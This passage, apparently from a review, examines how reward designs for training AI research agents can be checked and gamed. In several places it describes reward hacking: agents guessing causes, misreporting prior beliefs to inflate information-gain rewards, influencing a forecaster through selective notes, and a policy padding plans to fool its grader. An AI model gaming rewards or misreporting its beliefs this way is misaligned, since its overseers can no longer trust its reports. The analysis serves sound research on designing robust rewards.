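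After 16 updates of a GRPO-style algorithm, the model's success rate on 30 new replication cases rose from 22.1% to 72.1%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 44.6% with the same tools and token limits, but the limits cut some of its reasoning short. Lorup ran this training only once, so the result may vary with the random seed. He doesn't claim that the model learned to work out the experimental unit from a description of the study. When he reported the results, he had not opened the separate test set meant to check this.

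### Rewarding the answer or the steps

TRACE, the environment that Sun, Shi and He built, rewards only the answer. It simulates online advertising campaigns whose performance has changed, and the agent searches a database for the reason. The agent chooses which data to examine but can't run new experiments. Twelve answers are possible, including that nothing happened beyond ordinary variation. For some causes, the agent also has to name the affected segment of the audience, such as mobile users in the United States. The reward is

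$$r = 0.65\,r_{\text{attr}} + 0.30\,r_{\text{full}} + 0.05\,r_{\text{fmt}}$$

where $r_{\text{attr}}$ is 0 for a wrong cause and otherwise between 0.5 and 1, depending on how well the named segment matches the true one. The second term, $r_{\text{full}}$, is 1 only if the whole answer is right, and $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the verifier can read the answer. Suppose the agent names the right cause but reports the segment as the United States instead of mobile users in the United States. It gets half the segment right, so $r_{\text{attr}}$ is 0.75 and the reward about 0.54. The complete answer would earn 1, and a readable answer with the wrong cause 0.05.

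The agent must also cite evidence, but this evidence doesn't affect the reward. A correct guess backed by irrelevant evidence therefore earns as much as a careful diagnosis.

Training raised the share of cases that Qwen3.5-35B answered completely correctly from 15.9% to 63.7% after learning from demonstrations, and to 75.7% after reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 5 scored 68.6% without extra training. But reinforcement learning reduced Qwen's accuracy on cases where nothing had happened from 76% to 49%, measured over 100 attempts at 20 cases. False alarms and missed causes both receive a reward of 0.05, so there is no extra penalty for inventing a cause. A research agent with the same habit would invent explanations for differences that are only noise.

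*Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the steps of an analysis instead. Its system, SciDisco, contains 1,686 tasks in which an agent tests a hypothesis on an existing scientific data set. Each task has a hidden graph of the required steps, showing which must come before others. In one task, the agent tests whether the number of flu-like illnesses in one age group helps to predict the total a fixed number of weeks later. The ten steps include building the time-shifted data, fitting a model, checking its errors and trying alternative methods.

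If a task has $N$ steps, each accepted step earns $1/(N+1)$, and so does an accepted final answer. The flu task has ten steps, so each is worth 1/11, as is the final answer. The verifier accepts a step only if the agent's code and output match exactly one step that is currently available. An agent that repeats a step, jumps ahead or combines two steps in one action earns nothing for that turn. Training compares each turn's reward with the average for the same turn across the group, so a useful step in a failed attempt can still get credit.

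Xu and colleagues compared rewarding steps with ordinary GRPO, starting from the same demonstration-trained model. On DataSciBench, a set of data-science tasks, that model's success rate was 46.8%. Ordinary GRPO raised it to 49.5%, and rewarding steps instead raised it to 56.3%.

Rewarding steps depends on the builder's idea of a good investigation. Suppose a step-based verifier for the loss spike gave 0.25 each for running the diagnostic test, halving the learning rate, raising the precision and giving the correct answer, but credited the answer only after all three experiments. If bad data caused the spike, the diagnostic test and halving the learning rate are enough to prove it. An agent that stopped there with the right answer would score 0.5, while one that ran all three experiments and named the wrong cause would score 0.75. The builder can allow for other routes, but only those they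 have thought of.

Rewarding the answer avoids this problem because any method that reaches the right answer earns the reward. But guesses and shortcuts can also earn it, and a single reward at the end gives little guidance about which steps helped. Lorup's laboratory tasks combine the two approaches by giving a single reward at the end, with conditions on the analyses behind the answer. This makes it harder to succeed by guessing without rewarding the agent for every required step, but someone still has to define a valid analysis.

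Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) argue in *Discovery Foundation Models* that the final answer is not enough to judge the value of a negative result, because one such result may rule out months of future work. They propose recording how each result changed the state of the research. Using a planted truth addresses this objection only for results that help within the same episode.

Some of Lorup's harder levels are longer episodes called "campaigns", in which the agent answers several questions in a row, sometimes eight or more, about the same hidden system. Early results can become useful much later, and the agent doesn't have the budget to investigate each question from scratch. In the longest standard campaigns, older results also disappear from view, so the agent has to decide what to write down. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 14 five-stage campaigns it tried but only 8 of 14 with eight or more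 stages, compared with 13 for the oracle. In trials with longer campaigns still, the model usually failed because it hadn't recorded earlier results that it needed later. The expert-iteration study used only the single-question levels, so it didn't test whether training would improve record-keeping.

Lorup describes two earlier benchmarks for scientific discovery that test other parts of the problem. BoxingGym scores an agent's experiments by expected information gain and its explanation by whether it helps a second agent make predictions. In NewtonBench, agents must discover physical laws that its builders have altered, so remembering the textbook version isn't enough. Reasoning models find 70 to 100% of the laws in the easiest setting, but only two models exceed 6% in the hardest. According to Lorup, the builders of both benchmarks used them to test models, not to train them.

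### From planted causes to real research

Machine-learning code is well suited to planting known causes of failure, because a builder can start with working code and break it. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), a language model inserts bugs into data loading, model architecture, training or evaluation code. A second agent then has to find and repair them without seeing the original code. One of the checks runs the repaired code and measures how much of the lost performance it recovers.

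That check alone would again reward results, and in the loss-spike example an agent could pass it by clipping the gradients without finding the bug. To reward a diagnosis, the verifier also has to check which bug the agent found or test the repair in conditions where a workaround would fail.

A real training failure has no stored label for its cause. *Plumbline* (2026) describes how an agent can look for the cause anyway. The agent starts from the records of the failed run and narrows the search from the whole run to a line of code. At each level, it chooses the test that uses the fewest resources and could reject its current hypothesis. Rerunning the failed job with one change then confirms the cause or the fix. A reward function can check the rerun's result, but full-scale reruns take a lot of compute, and a successful one can confirm a fix without showing that the explanation is right.

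Another way to get known answers is to run every possible experiment in advance. *WhatWorkedBench* (2026) does this for small machine-learning workflows that run on ordinary processors. The agent can request the results of only some configurations and has to estimate how much each choice contributed. The benchmark then compares the agent's estimates with the full set of results.

One of its findings supports rewarding diagnosis separately from performance. For 13 of 22 sources with four adjustable choices, a standard statistical method given eight results picked the best configuration but missed the strict limit on errors in the estimated effects. If the reward had depended only on finding the best configuration, the method would have received full reward in those 13 cases. But running every combination in advance is practical only when each run takes little compute and there are few combinations.

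Published findings supply many more possible answers. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent that directs a larger coding model. They removed one results figure at a time from 100 well-known papers, which gave 242 training tasks and 68 test tasks. Faraday had an hour and one-seventh of a GPU to reproduce each missing figure, if necessary with a smaller version of the experiment.

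Faraday's reward was not a comparison with a known truth. A language-model judge examined its code, its actions and the original figure, then gave five scores between 0 and 1:

- how closely the new figure matches the original;
- how well the replication supports the paper's claim;
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes;
- whether the agent used its computing budget well;
- whether it followed its instructions honestly.

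The reward was the average of the five scores, based on three separate judgements to reduce noise. Three of the scores concerned how the agent carried out the experiment, so Faraday could earn credit for good work with an imperfect result. But a careful replication that failed because the original claim was false could lose marks on the first two scores. If it got 0 on both, the reward could not exceed 0.6. In Lorup's laboratory tasks, by contrast, rejecting a claim can earn the full reward.

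The same kind of judge rated Faraday above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the test tasks, which came from scientific uses of AI rather than the machine-learning papers used in training. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work in cases where the judge had rated it higher. This makes it less likely that Faraday had only learned to get high ratings from the judge, but those cases don't show whether experts would agree when the judge rated another agent higher.

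### How well the skills carry over

Faraday's results suggest that training on replication can help in neighbouring fields. Lorup also found some transfer after expert iteration. On three puzzle families he had kept out of training, success rose from 8.3% to 16.7%. The gains came from two families, and the third stayed at zero. In one of the two, which involved telling mechanisms apart, a model can succeed by running every experiment, so that part of the gain doesn't show that the model learned to choose experiments.

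The laboratory-trained model gives the clearest picture of how narrow the learning can be.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| New replication cases of the kind used in training | 22.1% | 72.1% |
| Comparing two measurement methods, not used in training | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Broader benchmark of laboratory data analysis | 50.1% | 60.5% |
| Steps in 38 workflows built from real replication data | 44.7% | 45.4% |

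The model improved on the broader benchmark mainly because it finished more of its answers, so the gain is little evidence of transfer. The share it completed in the required format rose from 81.3% to 97.6%. On questions that both versions answered, accuracy was about 64% before and after training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with a larger token budget, reached 84.9%. On the seven problems with real data, the trained model solved 4, down from 6 before training. Seven problems are too few to be sure of a decline, but the result doesn't support transfer.

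SciDisco's training carried over better to tasks that resembled it. On DiscoveryBench, where an agent forms hypotheses from scientific data, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 35.2%, up from 20.0% before training. On DABStep, a set of business data tasks, it rose only from 12.4% to 17.8%, while a smaller model built for data analysis reached 38.9%. Sun, Shi and He tested their trained model only on new cases from their own simulator and left unfamiliar causes for later work.

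Models trained to ask better questions in guessing games showed similarly modest results in medical interviews. Training on more kinds of problem may help. When Lorup replaced a third of the replication tasks with method comparisons, success on new method comparisons rose from 14.1% to 32.8%, though success on replication was 58.3% instead of 72.1%. Each mixture had only one training run, so the lower replication score could be due to chance, but the model improved at method comparison only when it had practised it.

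## Why are these rewards hard to check automatically in real research?

In nearly all the training runs in the earlier sections, someone already had the answer. A builder had planted the cause, a database held the withheld result, or a short program could compute the score. In open research no one has the answer yet, so each reward depends on something the verifier can't look up.

| Reward | What the verifier must know | How an agent can earn it without good research | Where a program can check it today |
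|---|---|---|---|
| Good result | The score and how noisy it is | Luck, reused test items, or a workaround such as clipping the gradients | Tasks with hidden test data, and code that a program can time |
| Information gain | Every plausible explanation, and how likely each result is under each one | Leaving explanations off the list, measuring trivia, or misreporting beliefs | Guessing games, and simulators with known probabilities |
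| Accurate prediction | The actual result, and whether the experiment worked as intended | Choosing experiments whose results are foregone conclusions | Questions that someone else has set, with results already on file |
| Correct diagnosis | The true cause | Guessing, or a shortcut that skips the investigation | Planted faults and simulated systems, behind a gate that keeps out known shortcuts |

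Rewarding results requires the least outside knowledge. The verifier's score can still be wrong because of luck, but more data would reduce that error. Most of the problems with the other three rewards would remain even with unlimited data.

### Explanations missing from the list

Kriz and colleagues trained a model with a list that contained only mammals, and it did badly on other animals. Anyone could have written a better list in that case, but in open research, a list of possible explanations may be missing one that nobody has thought of.

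Bisht and colleagues give an example from the study of crystals. In 1982, Dan Shechtman recorded a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which accepted theory ruled out for any crystal whose structure repeats. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years. The atoms turned out to be arranged in an ordered pattern that never exactly repeats, and Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 29 years after the discovery.

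Suppose a verifier had scored that measurement using a list of repeating structures, each of which gave the pattern a probability of 0.1%. Bayes' rule would leave the probabilities of these hypotheses unchanged, because they all predicted the result equally badly. The realised gain would be 0 bits, even though the result refuted every hypothesis on the list.

The builder could add an entry for "none of these". Suppose this entry has a prior of 5% and gives the pattern a probability of 10%. Its posterior is then 84%, and the reward for the measurement is about 3 bits. But the builder had to invent the 10%, since no one can calculate what an unknown explanation predicts. If the builder had picked 0.1% instead, the posterior would have stayed at 5% and the reward at zero. A more modest option is to flag any result that every listed hypothesis predicts badly, so that a person or another model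 can look for new explanations, although a faulty instrument could also produce such a result.

Complete lists of hypotheses are possible in some real laboratories. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied the functions of yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised their probabilities. But King considers it an unsolved challenge for AI to invent concepts that its designers did not specify.

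Asking several language models for hypotheses makes a list longer without making it much more varied. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 frontier models for new hypotheses that would extend published papers, then estimated how many were distinct. For materials science papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones, and using ten different models raised that to only 3.6.

Models are also unlikely to list the possibility that there is no effect. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, prompted 26 language models to propose hypotheses for puzzles taken from recent preprints. Human scientists rarely proposed null hypotheses, which claim that there is no effect or no difference, and every model proposed them even less often. This matters for a reward based on information because, if the list for a new training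 technique contains three reasons why it might work and no entry for "it doesn't work", a result showing no improvement can only shift belief among those three reasons.

### Beliefs that only the agent can see

An information reward compares an agent's beliefs before and after an experiment. If the verifier relies on the agent to report both, the agent can misreport either. Suppose an agent gives a true hypothesis a 50% chance, runs a test and then gives it 90%. The reward for this change in belief is $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.85 bits. If the agent had falsely claimed to start at 10%, the reward would have been $\log_2(0.9/0.1)$, or 3.17 bits.

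The agent doesn't know in advance whether the hypothesis is true, but the false report still raises its expected reward. If the test is right 90% of the time, an honest agent can expect 0.53 bits, one that starts by reporting 10% can expect 1.27, and one that starts by reporting 1% can expect 2.86. Training reinforces whatever way of stating beliefs earns more reward, so poor first forecasts could become more common without any deliberate deception.

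When the verifier has the true answer, scoring only the final forecast avoids the problem. All the attempts in a GRPO group start from the same question, so an honest starting belief would be about the same for each. Subtracting it would hardly change the advantages in the basic form, so the agent doesn't need to report it. A developer who wants to reward each experiment separately still needs the agent's beliefs between the first and the last.

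Another remedy is an independent belief model, such as the fixed one Kriz and colleagues used, which keeps the policy's statements about its own beliefs out of the calculation. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), a language model learns from a separate Bayesian agent whose beliefs and choice of questions a program can verify. However, the researchers saw no transfer of skills to a task they left out of training. Each new field may therefore need its own Bayesian model, and building one requires the list and probabilities that open research lacks.

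A second forecaster is easier to set up. It reads the project's records and gives a probability both before and after the experiment, and the verifier rewards the agent for the change. The agent can't misreport these probabilities, but it can influence them through what it writes. It might leave a fact out of its early notes and reveal it after the experiment, or write a persuasive account of a weak result. Showing the forecaster only the code and the raw output would remove some of this influence.

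Even with a second forecaster, the verifier still needs a known correct answer. Without one, it can only measure how far the forecast moved, and a misleading result can move the forecast as far as a sound one.

### Truth that comes late or never

Fields differ in how quickly and completely a system's errors can be detected. In mathematics, as Bisht and colleagues point out, a proof assistant either accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. In the search for new battery materials, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a rough indication of whether a material is stable. Trying to make the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the measurements. The GNoME system predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and other researchers had independently made 736 of them by the time its developers published the work.

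The goal can also change during the research. Suppose a material conducts much worse in the laboratory than a simulation predicted. A fixed reward for agreement between simulation and experiment would lead an agent to discard the material, whereas a researcher might use the mismatch to find out what is wrong with the simulation.

Some questions may never have an answer that anyone can check. This is common in AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a model would deceive its developers in a situation that nobody can safely create, and there is no score that defines success. A developer could train a hidden goal into a model and reward a research agent for finding it, because the developer would already know the answer. But a method that finds planted goals might still miss one that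 arose by itself during training.

Falck and colleagues argue that a reward signal for the broad goal of scientific research is hard, if not impossible, to define. Existing benchmarks provide one, but they think the innovations agents find on them tend not to generalise. They therefore trained on replication, where the judge can compare an agent's result with a published figure.

Replication could also give an early check on new claims. Suppose an agent earns a reward for a claimed effect only if an independent rerun also finds it. If the rerun detects a real effect 90% of the time and reports one that isn't there 5% of the time, a true claim is much more likely to earn the reward than a false one. But if the rerun uses the same faulty code or biased data, it will tend to agree with the original whether or not the claim is true. Using a different AI model for the rerun may not help much if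 both models make the same mistakes.

When a reward can only be checked later, the verifier could store the record of each experiment and assign the reward then. Long delays fit poorly with current training methods. GRPO compares attempts by the current policy, and if the check takes a year, further training will have changed the policy that ran the experiment. Delay also favours questions that are quick to settle. Suppose training counts only the answers that arrive within a year. A routine question with a reward of 0.5 and a 90% chance of an answer in that time yields 0.45 on average, while an important one with a reward of 1 and a 10% chance yields 0.10. The verifier can correct these averages by dividing each reward by the chance of an answer. However, this makes the important question's rare rewards ten times as large, which adds noise, and it can't correct for questions that never get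 an answer.

### When a negative result means something

A scheme that rewards good experiments regardless of outcome must reward some negative results, but negative results are easy to produce by accident. A test that is too weak to detect an effect, or that has a bug in it, will usually find nothing.

Statisticians call the chance that a test detects a real effect its *power*. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability $p$, and the test has power $w$ and a false-positive rate $\alpha$. After a null result, one in which the test finds no effect, the probability of the hypothesis is

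$$P(H \mid \text{null}) = \frac{p\,(1-w)}{p\,(1-w) + (1-p)(1-\alpha)}$$

If there is a chance $b$ that a silent bug makes the code show no effect regardless of the truth, the chance of a positive result falls from $w$ to $(1-b)w$ when the hypothesis is true and from $\alpha$ to $(1-b)\alpha$ when it is false. This table uses a prior of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Test | Belief after a null result | Belief after a positive result | Expected information gain |
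|---|---|---|---|
| 90% power | 10% | 95% | 0.62 bits |
| 30% power | 42% | 86% | 0.09 bits |
| 90% power, 40% chance of broken code | 32% | 95% | 0.27 bits |

A null result looks the same in the log whichever of these tests produced it. A verifier that treated the code in the last row as correct would calculate that the null result lowered the probability to 10%, when the right figure is 32%. Rewarding accurate forecasts would add to the problem by favouring weak tests, whose results are easier to predict. An honest forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.14 on the test with 30% power and 0.25 on the test with 90% power. An agent that knew its code was broken could predict the null result with certainty.

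Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, show how easily an agent can produce a null result on request. They gave two agents the same data from a US health survey and told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no such link. Both agents had to make defensible choices about whom to include and what to adjust for. The first estimated that the symptom score changed by −0.045 points for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre (95% confidence interval −0.068 to −0.023). The second estimated a change of 0.005 points (−0.050 to 0.060).

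The second interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the two analyses are compatible, but the second is less precise. If the first estimate is right, an analysis as imprecise as the second would detect the effect only about 36% of the time. The null result is therefore close to the 30% row of the table, and an agent rewarded for finding no effect would have received full reward for it.

A program can calculate a test's power before the experiment runs, but the calculation depends on the effect size the agent expects as well as the sample size and the noise, and the expected effect is the input most open to error. If an agent plans for 90% power but the true effect is half as large as it assumed, the real power is about 37%. This mistake is likely because an agent will often take the expected effect from an earlier result that stood out for being large, and such results tend to overestimate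 the true effect (the winner's curse).

Broken code calls for a different check, one whose outcome doesn't depend on the hypothesis. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022), a review of studies that journals accept before the results exist, recommends planning such checks. One example is a *positive control*, where the effect is known to be present. For the loss spike, the agent could put a known bug in a copy of the optimiser and confirm that the diagnostic test reports a mismatch.

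Suppose a positive control exposes three-quarters of the broken code in the table's last row and never fails working code. If the control passes, a null result lowers the probability of the hypothesis to 19% instead of 32%. A verifier could reward negative results only if a control has passed. But an agent could still choose a control that is too easy to pass, such as a bug so large that even a poor test would detect it.

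Even a well-controlled null result needs careful wording. Chambers and Tzavella warn against treating a statistically non-significant result as evidence that no effect exists. One alternative is equivalence testing, in which the researcher states in advance the smallest effect that would matter and checks whether the data rule it out. If a fall of 0.045 points matters, the second vitamin D analysis fails this check, since its interval extends to a fall of 0.050.

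### Judging the plan before the result exists

Scientists have already tried to reward designs instead of results. In a Registered Report, researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis to a journal before they do the research. Reviewers can ask for changes. If the plan passes review, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan and draw conclusions that fit the evidence. The reviewers check those conditions afterwards but can't revisit the methods. Journals began offering the format in 2013, and nearly 300 offered it by the time of Chambers and Tzavella's review.

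*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Even if every hypothesis had been true, studies with 90% power would have supported only 90% of them. Unless the studies had more than 90% power, a rate of 96% is hard to explain without selective reporting or flexible analysis.

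Registered Reports include many replications, which may be more likely to fail, but this explains little of the gap. The preprint *An excess of positive results* still found only 50% positive results after excluding direct replications. Authors might also use the format for riskier hypotheses, or it might attract more careful authors. Studies that counted other preregistered work alongside Registered Reports found smaller differences. *Preregistration in practice* cites two such comparisons. In one, 64% of preregistered papers had positive results, compared with 79% of others. In the other, the figures were 48% and 66%.

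More negative results don't by themselves show that the designs were better. As evidence of better design, Chambers and Tzavella cite an experiment in which 353 scientists rated Registered Reports clearly higher than standard papers for rigour and overall quality, and similarly for novelty and creativity. The experiment had not yet been peer reviewed.

Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that it will be followed. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis of 92 preregistered studies that led to published papers, of which only 15 had followed their plans completely. A training environment could enforce a plan better than a journal can, because a program can compare the registered code with the code the agent ran. The verifier would reward the agent for its plan only after confirming that the agent had followed it and that the controls had passed.

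Bisht and colleagues propose that AI systems register every hypothesis in a public, machine-readable repository before any simulation or laboratory test begins. They argue this would be easy for an agent, which would only have to send the repository a request as part of its normal work. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that agents should register a hash of each proposal, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Neither measure stops an agent from running an experiment in secret and registering it afterwards. In a training environment, the builder can prevent that by withholding computing time until the agent has registered its plan.

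### Paying for negative results and refutations

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* also argues for paying AI scientists to share negative results. Agents built on similar models are likely to follow the same dead ends, and writing up a failure takes them little effort. Without payment, an agent that bears the cost of a failed project may stick to safe, incremental work. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, wants databases of null results for training AI systems because the published record is a poor guide to what works. In one of Chauhan's rough estimates, psychology papers present 92% of hypotheses as successful, while only about 36% of studies replicate.

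A fixed reward for each negative result would encourage agents to test implausible ideas. Rewarding the information gained would limit this, since testing a hypothesis with a 2% chance of being true can yield at most 0.14 bits on average. But the verifier would then need an independent estimate of that 2%, which again raises the problem of whose beliefs to use.

Fa and Culjak want to reward attempts at refutation. Under their proposed "falsification-first" standard, a claim based on an agent's analysis of existing data would be incomplete without the best available attempt to refute it. They argue that scientists have neglected such attempts because the time could go into the next paper. If an agent can produce an analysis with almost no effort, it can produce the attempted refutations just as easily.

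POPPER designs a series of tests for a hypothesis and combines the evidence as it goes. It converts each test's p-value into an *e-value*, a number that averages at most 1 if the effect doesn't exist. If each new e-value would still average at most 1 given the earlier results, the system can multiply the e-values together and stop testing at any point. Claiming an effect only when the product reaches 20 keeps the risk of a false claim at or below 5%. For example, e-values of 4, 0.5 and 12 multiply to 24, which is enough to claim an effect. POPPER performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time, but it only analyses existing databases, so it cannot run a new experiment that might distinguish between two explanations of the same data.

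The number of attempted refutations is a poor reward because its value as evidence depends on how strong the attempts were. A false claim survives ten independent tests 35% of the time if each has a 10% chance of exposing it, but it survives a single test with a 90% chance of exposing it only 10% of the time. An agent that chooses the tests for its own claim has a reason to choose weak ones. Rewarding a second agent for refuting the claim reverses the incentive, but the vitamin D example shows how that agent could succeed with an imprecise analysis. The verifier would have to require adequate statistical power and working controls from both agents.

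### Graders for research plans

Judging a research plan takes expertise, and there aren't enough experts to score every attempt in a reinforcement-learning run. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used a language model as the grader. Other models extracted a research goal from each of thousands of published papers, along with a *rubric* of ten things that a good plan for that goal must include. For example, one item for a project on improving software tool documentation required a rule for deciding when to stop making changes.

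The policy, Qwen3-30B, received only the goal and wrote a plan. The grader, a frozen copy of the same model, also received the rubric and a reference solution. For each rubric item, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as specificity, no overlooked flaws, and efficient use of money and effort. The reward was the share of items with no violations, minus a penalty if the plan was longer than 750 words or in the wrong format. Without a length limit, plans had grown much longer during training.

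This kind of reward is useful in fields such as medicine, where trial and error is slow or dangerous, because it can score a plan without anyone running the experiment. A good plan can also earn full marks even if the experiment would give a negative result. Supervisors do much the same thing when they criticise a student's plan before the work starts.

Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare the original and trained models' plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They judged the trained model's plans more thorough in checking for confounders and rival hypotheses in 72.5% of comparisons, but more feasible in only 36.4% and clearer to carry out in 43.7%.

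None of this shows that the plans work, because nobody carried them out. In earlier studies cited by Si and colleagues, reviewers liked language models' ideas, but the ideas proved ineffective in practice. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they used experts' preferences in place of outcomes.

The rubrics also come from finished papers, so they contain some of what the original researchers learned. An open question has no such paper, so its grader would have to rely on something closer to general guidelines. In tests with a smaller policy, the share of rubric items that a separate grader accepted rose from 12.0% to 29.7% with the full training method, but only to 20.9% when the training grader had the general guidelines without the rubrics.

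The policy also learned to exploit flaws in its grader. Goel and colleagues monitored training with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, whose scores did not affect the reward. After about 120 steps, the training grader's scores kept rising, but the stronger model's scores began to diverge from them. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have fooled the training grader. The training grader also rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while the stronger model rated them as less efficient. Goel and colleagues used the policy from step 100 for their main results, but the experts' low marks for feasibility suggest that training had already done some damage by then.

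This safeguard requires a better grader than the one used in training. A developer working on the most capable model has no stronger model to use as the grader and would need human experts. Existing models are a weak substitute. When a jury of frontier models compared the same plans as the experts, its agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That may be enough to detect an average improvement over many plans, but the jury's judgment of any single plan is weak evidence.

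Bao and colleagues found similarly weak agreement between language models and scientists on research ideas. They had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own recent preprints. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility or any other quality. The models gave almost everything a score slightly above the middle of the scale, so their scores would barely distinguish good ideas from bad ones if used as training rewards.

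Training a grader on the scientists' ratings worked better. In biology, the resulting model agreed with a scientist's ratings about which of two ideas was more novel in 69% of pairs, which was more feasible in 62%, and which was more likely to be true in 67%. Bao and colleagues compare these figures with the 61% agreement between human reviewers of conference papers, although those reviewers judged whole papers rather than short hypotheses.

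Predicting scientists' preferences more accurately could still produce a poor reward for informative experiments. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own. When deciding whether they would take up an idea, they also weighted its probability of being true about two and a half times as heavily as its novelty. An agent trained to please them would have a reason to propose hypotheses that are almost certainly right. If a hypothesis already has a 95% chance of being true, even a perfect test yields no more than 0.29 bits of information on average.
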